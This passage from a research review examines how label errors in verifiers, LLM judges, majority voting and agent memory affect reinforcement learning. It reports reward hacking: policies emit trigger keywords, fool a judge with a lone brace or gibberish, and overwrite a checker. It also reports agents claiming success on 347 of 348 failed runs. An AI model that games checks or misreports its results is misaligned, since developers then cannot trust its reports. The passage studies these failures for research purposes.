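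Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. When the rule rejected a format, the model stopped using it and then improved normally. This happened even when the rule rejected all English answers, so that almost every correct answer initially failed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, both habits that no designer would want. In one case, random errors may have done more than slow learning: when the rule rejected half of OLMo's successes, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

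With the tolerance error, the rule was accepting nearly every failure by about step 50. All four attempts at a question then usually had the same label, which made their advantages zero, and learning stopped. The keyword "Certainly" led to a similar result. The model put the word at the start of otherwise sensible arithmetic and received the reward whether or not the answer was right, so the reward provided little pressure to improve further.

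**Collapse.** With "python" as the keyword, the model wrote a short Python program and then made up the output, since it could not run code. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. The keyword changed the model's whole method of answering, not just its wording, and the new method was useless.

OLMo3-32B, a larger model, showed the same three outcomes, as did repeated runs with different random seeds. The untrained models rarely used these keywords, so the initial false-positive rate did not predict the collapse. The same was true of the one-sided tolerance range described earlier, which had a lower initial false-positive rate but ended up accepting nearly all failures, with OLMo affected most.

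### Which triggers do damage

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, computed from true outcomes, of the attempts that contain the trigger. It is positive if those attempts are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the keyword. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of them show the pattern:

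| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work, such as "to the result", spread and caused a plateau whether they were common or rare. Common phrases associated with bad work caused a collapse. One such phrase, "Reason step by", comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat them endlessly instead of answering. Rarer phrases associated with bad work mostly disappeared and did no harm.

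Rarity may protect the policy because a rare phrase has less time to spread before it loses its advantage. An attempt with the keyword always earns a reward, so at first it does better than the average attempt. That advantage shrinks as honest success becomes more common.

To exploit a labelling error, the policy must also be able to produce the trigger reliably. When the rule accepted any answer of a certain length, the models had trouble hitting that length, and the error usually only delayed learning. When the "python" error worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it at all. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same error had no effect on it.

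### Using an oracle on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues also tried to remedy this by replacing the faulty rule with the perfect one on some training steps. Where the faulty rule alone led to a plateau, using the perfect rule on one step in ten recovered most of the lost performance. In the "python" case, using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and using it on every second step was needed to prevent it.

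With the oracle, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty rule then accepted every attempt, so the advantages in its steps were zero and the models learned only from the oracle's steps. This explains why the remedy works and why the rule's false-positive rate still rose to nearly 100%. A developer who monitored only that rate would conclude that the remedy had failed.

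### A judge that the policy learned to fool

Egashira and colleagues introduced errors deliberately, but policies also find unintended ones. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the Hugging Face matcher, and in some runs a small language model rechecked the answers the matcher rejected. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests for the best version from each run.

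| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 55.0 |
| Matcher and an off-the-shelf judge | 57.3 |
| Matcher and the same judge, fine-tuned for checking | 55.6 |

The difference between the first two rows is the performance lost to the matcher's false negatives. More training did not close this gap, so here natural false negatives did more than delay learning.

Fine-tuning had raised the judge's precision on a fixed set of answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. During training, however, the judge's reward rose sharply at around step 450, while the reward from an oracle, GPT-4o, did not. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, both of which the judge accepted, and its true performance then fell steeply.

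The off-the-shelf judge had a similar weakness, accepting 24% of empty symbols in a separate test, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the error. If so, a stronger one might. A third kind of judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, was almost immune to these tricks, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's throughout training.

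Whether a policy finds such an error also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. An agent that can edit files may be able to get a wrong label more directly, by overwriting the program that checks it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model overwrote the checker in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

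### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some natural false positives barely affect what the policy learns. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 short programming tasks from MBPP. The original set has about three tests per task and accepts many wrong programs, while the other has about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing its main predictions and analyses before the data existed. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on each set, with five runs per set, and scored the models on 292 other tasks with similarly large test suites.

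Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The upper bound on the held-out gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered limit of 1.5.

However, the wrong programs were not rare. A simple check before training, using 16 sample programs per task, had identified the tasks with leaky tests. On those tasks, 46% of the rewarded attempts failed the larger test set, compared with 2% on the other tasks. As noted earlier, only about half of the rewarded programs that fail the larger test set are wrong.

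The policy did not learn to produce more wrong programs that were rewarded. Their share of the rewarded attempts stayed flat over 400 steps. It also did not grow over 800 steps with two other model families, although the test for one of these families was too weak to detect a modest rise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

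Zhang concludes that training with the leaky tests selected errors the policy already made and did not teach it a new exploit. A wrong program that genuinely attempts the task has no single trigger that the policy can repeat on the next task. When a correct and an incorrect program in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so training does not favour the incorrect one. The risk comes from groups where every accepted program is wrong, because all the positive advantage then goes to failures. These made up 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program.

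The study covers small models, short programs and short training runs, so larger models or longer runs might still find something to exploit. In an analysis that was not preregistered, the models trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse on held-out tasks of the leaky kind, but a second model family showed the opposite. In the SWE-Gym experiment described earlier, adding tests that reject wrong patches also made no detectable difference to the trained agent.

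### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

An answer key can contain errors that the policy already tends to make. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) suggested that such errors hardly matter. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a key made up entirely of the model's own wrong answers, its MATH-500 score was within 5 points of the score from training on correct answers.

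Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key. Of 20 answers labelled wrong, 8 were right, either because the question had several valid answers or because the matcher had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang cleaned the data with GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, removing 16.4% of the entries. This left 12,769 questions with answers that were really wrong.

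Training on this cleaned set of wrong answers gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than training on correct answers did. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were.

Zhu and Kang describe the cause as a confirmation-bias loop. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so it could earn rewards easily. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as in training with correct labels, and its answers became less varied. Given several attempts per question, it solved fewer questions than the untrained model, although it did slightly better with a single attempt.

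The theory of random errors does not explain why the model avoided a complete collapse, since a rule with a wrong key never accepts a correct answer but accepts some wrong ones, which makes J negative. The model probably avoided it because each error applies to only one question. The model can learn a particular wrong answer to a training question, but it cannot reuse that answer on a new question, whereas the habit of boxing its answer remains useful.

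Replacing the key with random whole numbers did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. This rule accepts almost no attempts, but when one attempt in a group of 16 happens to match the random number, its advantage is +3.9. The model's few updates are therefore strong, and they reward guesses.

Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from human annotation errors. They corrected the faulty annotations in the sample of 600 database questions mentioned earlier. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. The five models tested had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, so large models are harmed too. Several changes to the training algorithm, including a correction designed for noisy labels, did not reliably restore the lost points.

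### When label errors are harmless and when they are destructive

These results look contradictory if one compares only error rates. Flipping the labels on 40% of questions cost one model 4 points, while a keyword that the model almost never used reduced another to nearly zero. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the contradiction by sorting their 58 studies by kind of error. They conclude that the kind of error determines what sort of damage training suffers, and that the rate then determines how much. The cases above fit this account:

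| Kind of error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random, with J above zero | Slower learning, and a lower final level under a fixed budget or a KL penalty |
| False negatives that the policy can avoid | Delay, sometimes with an odd new habit |
| False positives with no repeatable trigger | Inflated reward, little change in ability |
| Wrong answers attached to particular questions | A loss that grows with the error rate |
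| Exploitable false positives | Plateau or collapse, even from a low initial rate |

The claim that imperfect rules are good enough comes mainly from studies that flipped labels at random, while studies like Zhu and Kang's, where the wrong labels follow the model's own errors, are the source of the claim that noisy labels are destructive. Both claims can be true because a policy can't learn to predict random errors in the labels but can easily repeat its own mistakes.

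A developer usually doesn't know in advance which row of the table applies. Whether a false positive is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the rule, as the off-the-shelf judge and the instruction-tuned Qwen model both showed. A judge's overall accuracy is only a rough guide. In one study in the survey, judges at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, and judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

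Most of the surveyed evidence comes from mathematics problems and Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on many-step tasks and measured the effect of labelling errors. The SWE-Gym audit has since done so, but only for one model and one kind of task.

### Improvement from random rewards

A rule that assigns labels by coin toss has J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic learning. Yet Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gain mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

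Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits the proportion by which a single update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards push token probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping can leave a small net push towards what the model already tends to write. This model tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to suit mathematics.

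*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for the Qwen model but not for Llama. It attributes the gains to the test instead. Gupta and Joshi report the strongest evidence for this view. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. On a new benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The format of the questions may also have made the untrained model look worse than it was, which would exaggerate any improvement.

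*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are and carries no useful information about correctness. It also argues that its training questions do not overlap with the data used to build Qwen2.5-Math, but this leaves open the main concern, which is whether the model had seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi also cite findings that the net training signal from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too, which would suggest that the original model's strength causes the improvement.

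A later experiment supports the idea that training brings out an ability the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens, which have no answer. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but the outcome was very different without the instruction. A Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. The model can't have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the instruction must have prompted useful behaviour that some of the random updates then made more frequent.

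These explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of the gain in a particular model. Whichever applies, a higher benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the labels were correct. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing that score with the scores from two other runs, one with random rewards and one that rewards only the answer's format. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, a model trained entirely on wrong answers still beat its untrained version when each had a single attempt, and only the comparison with format rewards showed that the labels had contributed nothing.

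## Labels that the agent gives to its own work

The answer keys, tests and judges described so far are separate from the agent. Zhu and Kang's key, made of a model's wrong answers, comes closest to an exception, but it stayed fixed during training. Developers who have many tasks but no answers sometimes use the current policy to produce the labels as well. The same mistake in the model can then produce both a wrong answer and the label that marks it correct, and every update to the policy also changes the labelling rule.

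### Pseudo-labels in image classifiers

The problem is older than language-model agents. Labelled photographs cost much more than unlabelled ones, so researchers tried pseudo-labelling, in which a network learns from a few labelled images, predicts the classes of the rest, and then trains on those predictions as if they were labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network fits its incorrect pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them, and becomes harder to correct. This is usually called confirmation bias.

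They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it true labels for either 500 or 4,000 of about 45,000 images. After each pass through the data, the network's latest predictions replaced the old pseudo-labels. The table gives the error rate on images not used for training.

| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
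| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With blended images | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, a batch of 100 images contained only about one true label, so the network learned almost entirely from its own pseudo-labels. A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error of about 44% in a separate test with extra image augmentation, so the plain pseudo-labels may have increased the error.

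Both remedies weaken the loop. Blending (mixup) trains the network on mixtures of two images, with their labels mixed in the same proportions, which makes it less confident. Repeating the labelled images gives every batch some information that did not come from the network, so even a few true labels can make a large difference. More repetition is not always better, since with 500 labels, using 64 labelled images per batch raised the error to 19.4%.

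Arazo and colleagues also tracked how confident the network was when it was wrong. This confidence rose steeply during training, and both remedies reduced it. Training on bad pseudo-labels raises the network's confidence, so a developer can't rely on that confidence to identify them.

### Majority voting

Language models can label their own work by majority voting. The model answers the same question many times. The training process then treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it.

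Voting can find the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The right answer will almost always win a vote among 64 attempts, and when it does, all 64 labels are correct. Training on them can raise success on that question from 40% towards 100% without a correct answer supplied from outside.

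Most of the labels can be right even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose that, of 64 attempts, 5 agree on a wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 57 are scattered over many other wrong answers. The rule rewards the 5 and rejects the rest. It mislabels those 5 and the 2 right attempts but correctly rejects the other 57, so 89% of the labels are right.

That percentage makes the rule look better than it is. With GRPO's formula, each of the five agreeing attempts gets an advantage of +3.4 and every other attempt gets −0.3. Training therefore reinforces only a wrong answer and lowers the probability of the two right attempts, along with that of the other wrong ones. On this question the rule accepts none of the successes and 8% of the failures, so J is slightly negative. Early training can still improve the policy overall if the vote is right on enough other questions. A lead of 5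 to 2 is also small, so a different answer may win the next vote on the same question.

The danger is that the wrong answer's lead grows. The first row of this table is the example above, and the other rows show how the same question might look later.

| Stage | Right attempts | Agreed wrong answer | Scattered wrong answers | Average reward | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 5 | 57 | 8% | 89% |
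| Middle | 2 | 30 | 32 | 47% | 50% |
| Late | 1 | 60 | 3 | 94% | 5% |

The average reward is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so it rises whenever the policy's answers become more uniform, whether or not they become more accurate. A developer who watches only the training reward would see what looks like steady progress on a question that the policy can no longer solve.

### What happens in training

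Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested several kinds of self-labelling on arithmetic problems they generated themselves, so the model could not have seen them before. Using new problems matters because, as described earlier, some Qwen models improve on well-known mathematics tests even with random rewards. Random rewards produced no improvement on the new problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 test problems, with 16 attempts at each.

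| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Correct answers | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Share of attempts with the same answer | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| The model's own confidence | 60.4% | 61.5% |
| The model's judgment of its attempts | 48.3% | 70.6% |

Majority voting raised average accuracy by 16 points, but the share of problems that the model could solve at all fell by 29 points. After training, the two figures were only 3 points apart, so the model must have been giving the same answer to each problem nearly every time. It was almost always right on problems where the majority answer was right and almost always wrong on the others, including many that it used to solve occasionally.

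The reward in the fourth row is the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so the five agreeing attempts in the example would each get 0.08 instead of 1. This reward did no better than the plain vote, probably because a wrong answer that wins the vote still gets the highest advantage in its group.

Training a model on its own judgments of its attempts can be worse than not training it at all. In a second experiment, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and competition mathematics, self-judging lowered the average score on six tests from 25.7% to 13.4%, while majority voting raised it to 33.0%.

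### Measuring the loop

Tan and colleagues use three measures to describe these failures:

- Reward noise is the average gap between the reward an attempt received and the reward that a correct answer key would have given. In the example it is 7/64, or 11%. Whenever the vote is wrong, it equals the winning answer's share plus the right answer's share.
- Self-feedback is 1 minus the average gap between the reward used for training and the reward that the policy's own attempts would have produced. It is always 1 when a single policy votes on its own answers.
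- Skew compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives with the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative value means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

When a single policy labelled its own work, reward noise built up during training and the errors were increasingly false positives. To separate the causes, the researchers added errors with chosen properties to correct rewards. More noise lowered the final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, false positives were more harmful than false negatives, and errors that followed the policy's own answers were more harmful than errors that didn't. Strong self-feedback helped on questions where the vote was right and hurt where it was wrong.

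They also repaired the labels from majority voting during training, using the true answers.

| Labels repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Repairing 30% of the false positives helped about as much as repairing every false negative. The comparison is not quite even, because there are more false positives to repair. When a wrong answer wins the vote, at least as many attempts gave that answer as gave the right one.

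The most informative result comes from removing all false positives. Every attempt on a question with a wrong vote then gets 0, so the question has no effect on the policy. The model learns only from questions where its vote is right, and that was enough to match training on correct answers. So the main problem with majority voting is that it returns a label when it should return none. Without an oracle, though, nobody knows which votes are wrong.

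### Pooling the votes of several policies

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose, called RLER, makes the label depend less on any single policy. Several copies of the model attempt each question, and the software pools their attempts before counting votes. Each copy then trains on a different part of the question set, so the copies drift apart. The reward mixes two terms:

reward = α × (1 if the answer won the vote, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × the answer's share of all attempts

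Here α is the group's confidence in the winning answer. When confidence is low, the update uses fewer of the attempts that gave the winning answer. At the end of training, the copies are merged into one model.

With four copies and the same total number of attempts, average accuracy on the arithmetic problems reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% when the labels came from a single policy's majority vote and 93.2% when they came from correct answers. On competition mathematics, two copies reached 37.5%, close to the 38.9% from correct answers, but those tests are less reliable for a Qwen model. The main extra requirement is memory, which grows with the number of copies.

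Pooling helps only if the copies make different mistakes, and these copies all started as the same model. The pooled vote was at most 5 points more accurate than the average copy's vote, and this advantage shrank to 2 points by the end of training. When the pooled vote was wrong, the method still gave the wrong reward to about half of the attempts it used. Separately trained models may not be much more independent. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

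### Building labels from easier parts

Another way to weaken the loop is to ask the model a different question when making the label. A model that can't solve a long problem may still solve its parts, and the software can join those answers into a label for the whole. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Self-Improvement* on tasks that grew longer with every round of training. In one task, the model had to write a chain of text-processing commands. To make the label, it wrote each command separately and the software joined them. The comparison method used the model's direct answer to the whole problem as the label.

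The researchers checked the labels against true answers afterwards. The table shows the share that were correct in the first and last rounds.

| Task | Rounds | Built from parts | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through connected rooms | 12 | 99.1% → 93.8% | 0% throughout |
| Finding the longest run of one symbol | 8 | above 96% throughout | 87.1% → 54.9% |
| Adding long numbers | 8 | above 96% throughout | 0% throughout |
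| Writing chains of commands | 3 | 90.6% → 80.6% | 7.9% → 0.5% |
| Answering multi-step questions (9-billion-parameter model) | 3 | 65.2% → 70.5% | 53.2% → 46.1% |

Labels built from parts were more accurate than direct labels in every round, though their accuracy sometimes fell below its starting level. The problems got longer each round, so some of this decline reflects harder tasks rather than feedback from earlier mistakes. After the last round, the model trained on labels built from parts also did better, writing 83% to 94% of command chains correctly, depending on their length, compared with at most 11% for the model trained on direct labels.

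The reason is that the errors have a ceiling:

share of wrong labels ≤ chance that any part is wrong + chance that joining fails even when every part is right

Suppose a problem has five parts and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If correct parts always combine into a correct answer, at most 25% of the labels are wrong, which is the sum of the five error rates. Labels built from parts are more accurate than direct labels whenever this sum is below the model's error rate on the whole problem.

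Each term can spoil the method. In the route task, a model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms reached 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

In addition problems, joining fails when one block carries into the next. For example, the software split 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joined the results as 33105 instead of 3405. Without a filter, such errors made 62% of the labels wrong in the first round and 97% in the last, and final accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits was 33.5%. With a filter that discarded every sum with a carry between blocks, accuracy was 93.7%. The figures in the table come from the filtered runs.

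A filter can introduce bias by leaving some cases out. When the software joins the strings 01111 and 11200, the digit 1 appears six times in a row, but the longest run in either part is four. Discarding these cases removed the incorrect labels, but it also meant that no label contained a run longer than those in the parts. The trained model was 97.6% accurate overall but failed almost every time a run across the join was three or more symbols longer than the longest run in either part. In the addition task, by contrast, the model learned to carry within blocks and could apply this across block boundaries too. Correct labels with a systematic gap may therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on whether the model can generalise to the missing cases.

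A correct label also doesn't guarantee that the steps were correct. In the last round of the question-answering task, 37% of the labels were right even though at least one intermediate answer differed from the reference. Some of these answers may have differed only in wording.

The method's main limitation is that Shin and colleagues supplied the division into parts and the joining rule, so the labels did not come from the model alone. Giving the original model the parts during the test also sometimes worked better than training. On command chains, it scored 94.9% when given the steps one at a time, while the trained model scored 88.1% when given the whole chain at once.

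### Storing episodes in memory

An agent's own labels can also affect its behaviour through memory. Many agents retrieve the stored episodes most similar to a new task and place them in the model's input as examples. The labelling rule determines which episodes these agents store.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks from network traffic. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The researchers compared four rules for adding episodes:

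- Add nothing.
- Add every episode.
- Add the episodes that a language model accepts.
- Add the episodes that agree with the true answer, as a stand-in for careful human review.

They also tested deletion by track record, which removes a record if the agent has used it several times and the resulting episodes scored badly on average. These scores came from the same judge that controlled additions. The table gives each agent's success rate.

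| Memory rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion by track record | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Add what agrees with the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion by track record | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

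All three agents did worse when they stored everything in memory than when they stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The language model's labels helped a great deal with health records but made the driving agent worse than if it had stored nothing new.

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. A wrong record therefore leads to a similar mistake on the next similar task, and if the rule accepts that episode too, the memory holds two wrong examples. Pseudo-labelling has the same feedback loop, except that the errors build up in the model's weights instead of in stored text.

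The researchers measured how errors spread by comparing the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same records, but with the correct path in place of the agent's own. When the memory stored every episode, or every episode that the language model accepted, the gap widened as the run continued. With the strict rule, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent outperformed the version with correct records.

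Deleting records by track record improved all three agents when the scores came from true answers. With the language model's scores, it lowered the driving agent's performance by 3 points and the network agent's by more than 7. When scores are biased, the agent both adds bad records and deletes good ones. A simpler rule, which deletes records that the agent rarely retrieves, needs no labels. It usually shrank the memory by more than half and lowered performance by less than 2 points, but it doesn't remove the errors.

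### Failures recorded as good practice

Some systems store written lessons instead of whole episodes, which gives the model another chance to mislabel its work. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on tasks that each model had already failed three times. The models learned only from failed episodes and were not told that the episodes had failed. The systems included ReasoningBank (the memory described earlier) and two others that rewrite an agent's instructions.

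The researchers then compared the stored lessons with the episodes. In 20% to 44% of the updates they reviewed, depending on the model, system and task, a lesson presented an action that had contributed to the failure as good practice. One lesson recommended an exhaustive search that had used up the agent's budget. Between 25% and 53% of updates gave the wrong cause, and between 20% and 35% turned a conditional observation into a general rule, such as "always go back from a results page". An update could contain more than one of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made fewer of them than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, but still recorded false successes in 20% to 32% of its updates.

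When the researchers kept only the lessons they had verified by hand, the agents recovered somewhat more of the tasks that the lessons came from. On new tasks, however, four of the five configurations did no better than an agent with no lessons. This suggests that a correct account of a failure may be too specific to the original task to help with others. Giving the system the true outcome of each episode brought limited gains on new tasks, and learning from successful episodes brought larger ones. But the successful episodes came from tasks that the model could already solve reliably, so the larger gains may come partly from the difference in tasks.

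### Correct records that go out of date

A stored success can also become a bad example even if it was labelled correctly. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. An agent first completed a task, and the episode counted only if a program confirmed that the stored result was right. The agent then did a similar task, in some runs after the service had silently switched versions. The new version accepted calls in the old form without an error but ignored the unknown field, so the calendar saved an event with no participants.

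The researchers tested six models. When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, the success rates were:

- 63% with no earlier task
- 100% with an earlier task on the same version
- 23% with an earlier task on the other version

With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The experienced agents had mostly stopped looking things up. At most 6% of their runs searched the documentation before the first change to the service, and some used the old field name even when the tool's current definition listed the new one.

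The agents also reported their failures as successes. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done. If a memory system used these reports as labels, it would store almost every failure as another successful example of the outdated call. Deleting entries by their track record wouldn't help if the scores came from the same reports.

On tasks that the agent could not do without its earlier experience, a silent change lowered success with every form of memory. The loss was 53 points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and 20 to 30 points when the agent relied on a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Success after a change was lower when the conversation contained more earlier tasks, at 46% with one, 33% with three and 26% with ten.

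The table shows what happened when the researchers added a warning or an instruction, with the earlier task still in the conversation.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| General instruction to check the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
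| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result was the only method that helped in both settings, because it gives the agent evidence about the true outcome that doesn't depend on its memory, but it more than doubled the number of model calls per task. When the service returned the stored object after every change, success rose from 45% to 79% with less overhead. In most of the remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and did nothing about it.

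The content of a stored episode matters, as well as whether it succeeded. In one test, Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one in which the agent made the call and then read back the result to check it. The agents copied the check along with the outdated call, and success after a silent change was 88% instead of 46%. Storing mainly successful episodes that end with a check might therefore reduce the drop in success when tools change, although the researchers tested this only with hand-written histories in the conversation.

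## What happens over many rounds of retraining

A biased rule changes the policy, and the changed policy produces the data for the next round. Over many rounds, the bias can fade, settle at some level or keep growing. In the invented example, the bias grew until the shortcut had replaced most of the honest work, but that calculation assumed perfect copying and a shortcut that works on every task. Researchers have proved more general results about such loops, mostly for models much simpler than an agent.

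### Where a filtered loop settles

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated retraining on filtered synthetic data. It uses linear regression, where an output *y* depends on inputs *x* through unknown coefficients θ*, plus random noise. The first estimate of θ* comes from a small set of real data. In each round, the current estimate is used to generate synthetic data, a filter accepts or rejects each point, and the next estimate is computed from the accepted points alone.

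The filter has a centre θc, which is the set of coefficients that it treats as right. It accepts a point if

|*y* − *x*·θc| ≤ *r* × (length of *x*) + an allowance for noise

The distance between θc and θ* is the filter's bias, and a smaller *r* makes the filter more selective.

A single round of filtering reduces the variance of the estimate by removing points that reflect chance variation in the original data, but it also adds bias by pulling the estimate towards θc. The round helps if the first effect outweighs the second. Generating more synthetic data removes only the randomness of the generation step, so even with an unbiased filter, the estimate needs several rounds to reach the true value.

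Yi and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the distance between the estimate and the centre, θc, by at least a constant factor. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the estimate converges to θc, not to θ*. The filter's selectivity affects only how fast it converges. Without a filter, the estimate doesn't move toward any particular value, so adding more synthetic data can keep the error bounded but can't reduce it.

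Suppose there is one coefficient, with a true value of 0. The filter's centre is 0.5, the first estimate is −2, and each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the centre by 0.6. Without noise, the estimate after *k* rounds is 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.6^*k*, so it converges to the filter's centre instead of the true value.

| Rounds | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
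| 2 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The estimate passes close to the truth on its way to the centre. After ten rounds the error is a quarter of its starting value, so a developer who compared only the first and last versions would see a success and miss that round 3 was far better. A filter that improves a poor model can also damage a good one. If the first estimate had been 0.2, for example, the error would have grown from the first round.

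Yi and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a 60-round simulation, where the estimate settled at the centre of a biased filter and got there sooner when the filter was more selective. They also tried two settings that the theorem doesn't cover:

- **Handwritten digits.** An image generator started from 500 real images. A second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, selected the best 10% of the output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's distance from real images (lower is better) was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Filters trained on fewer real images led to an early plateau or a decline.
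- **News summaries.** A language model with 135 million parameters retrained on the eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written references. Its scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they hovered around the starting level.

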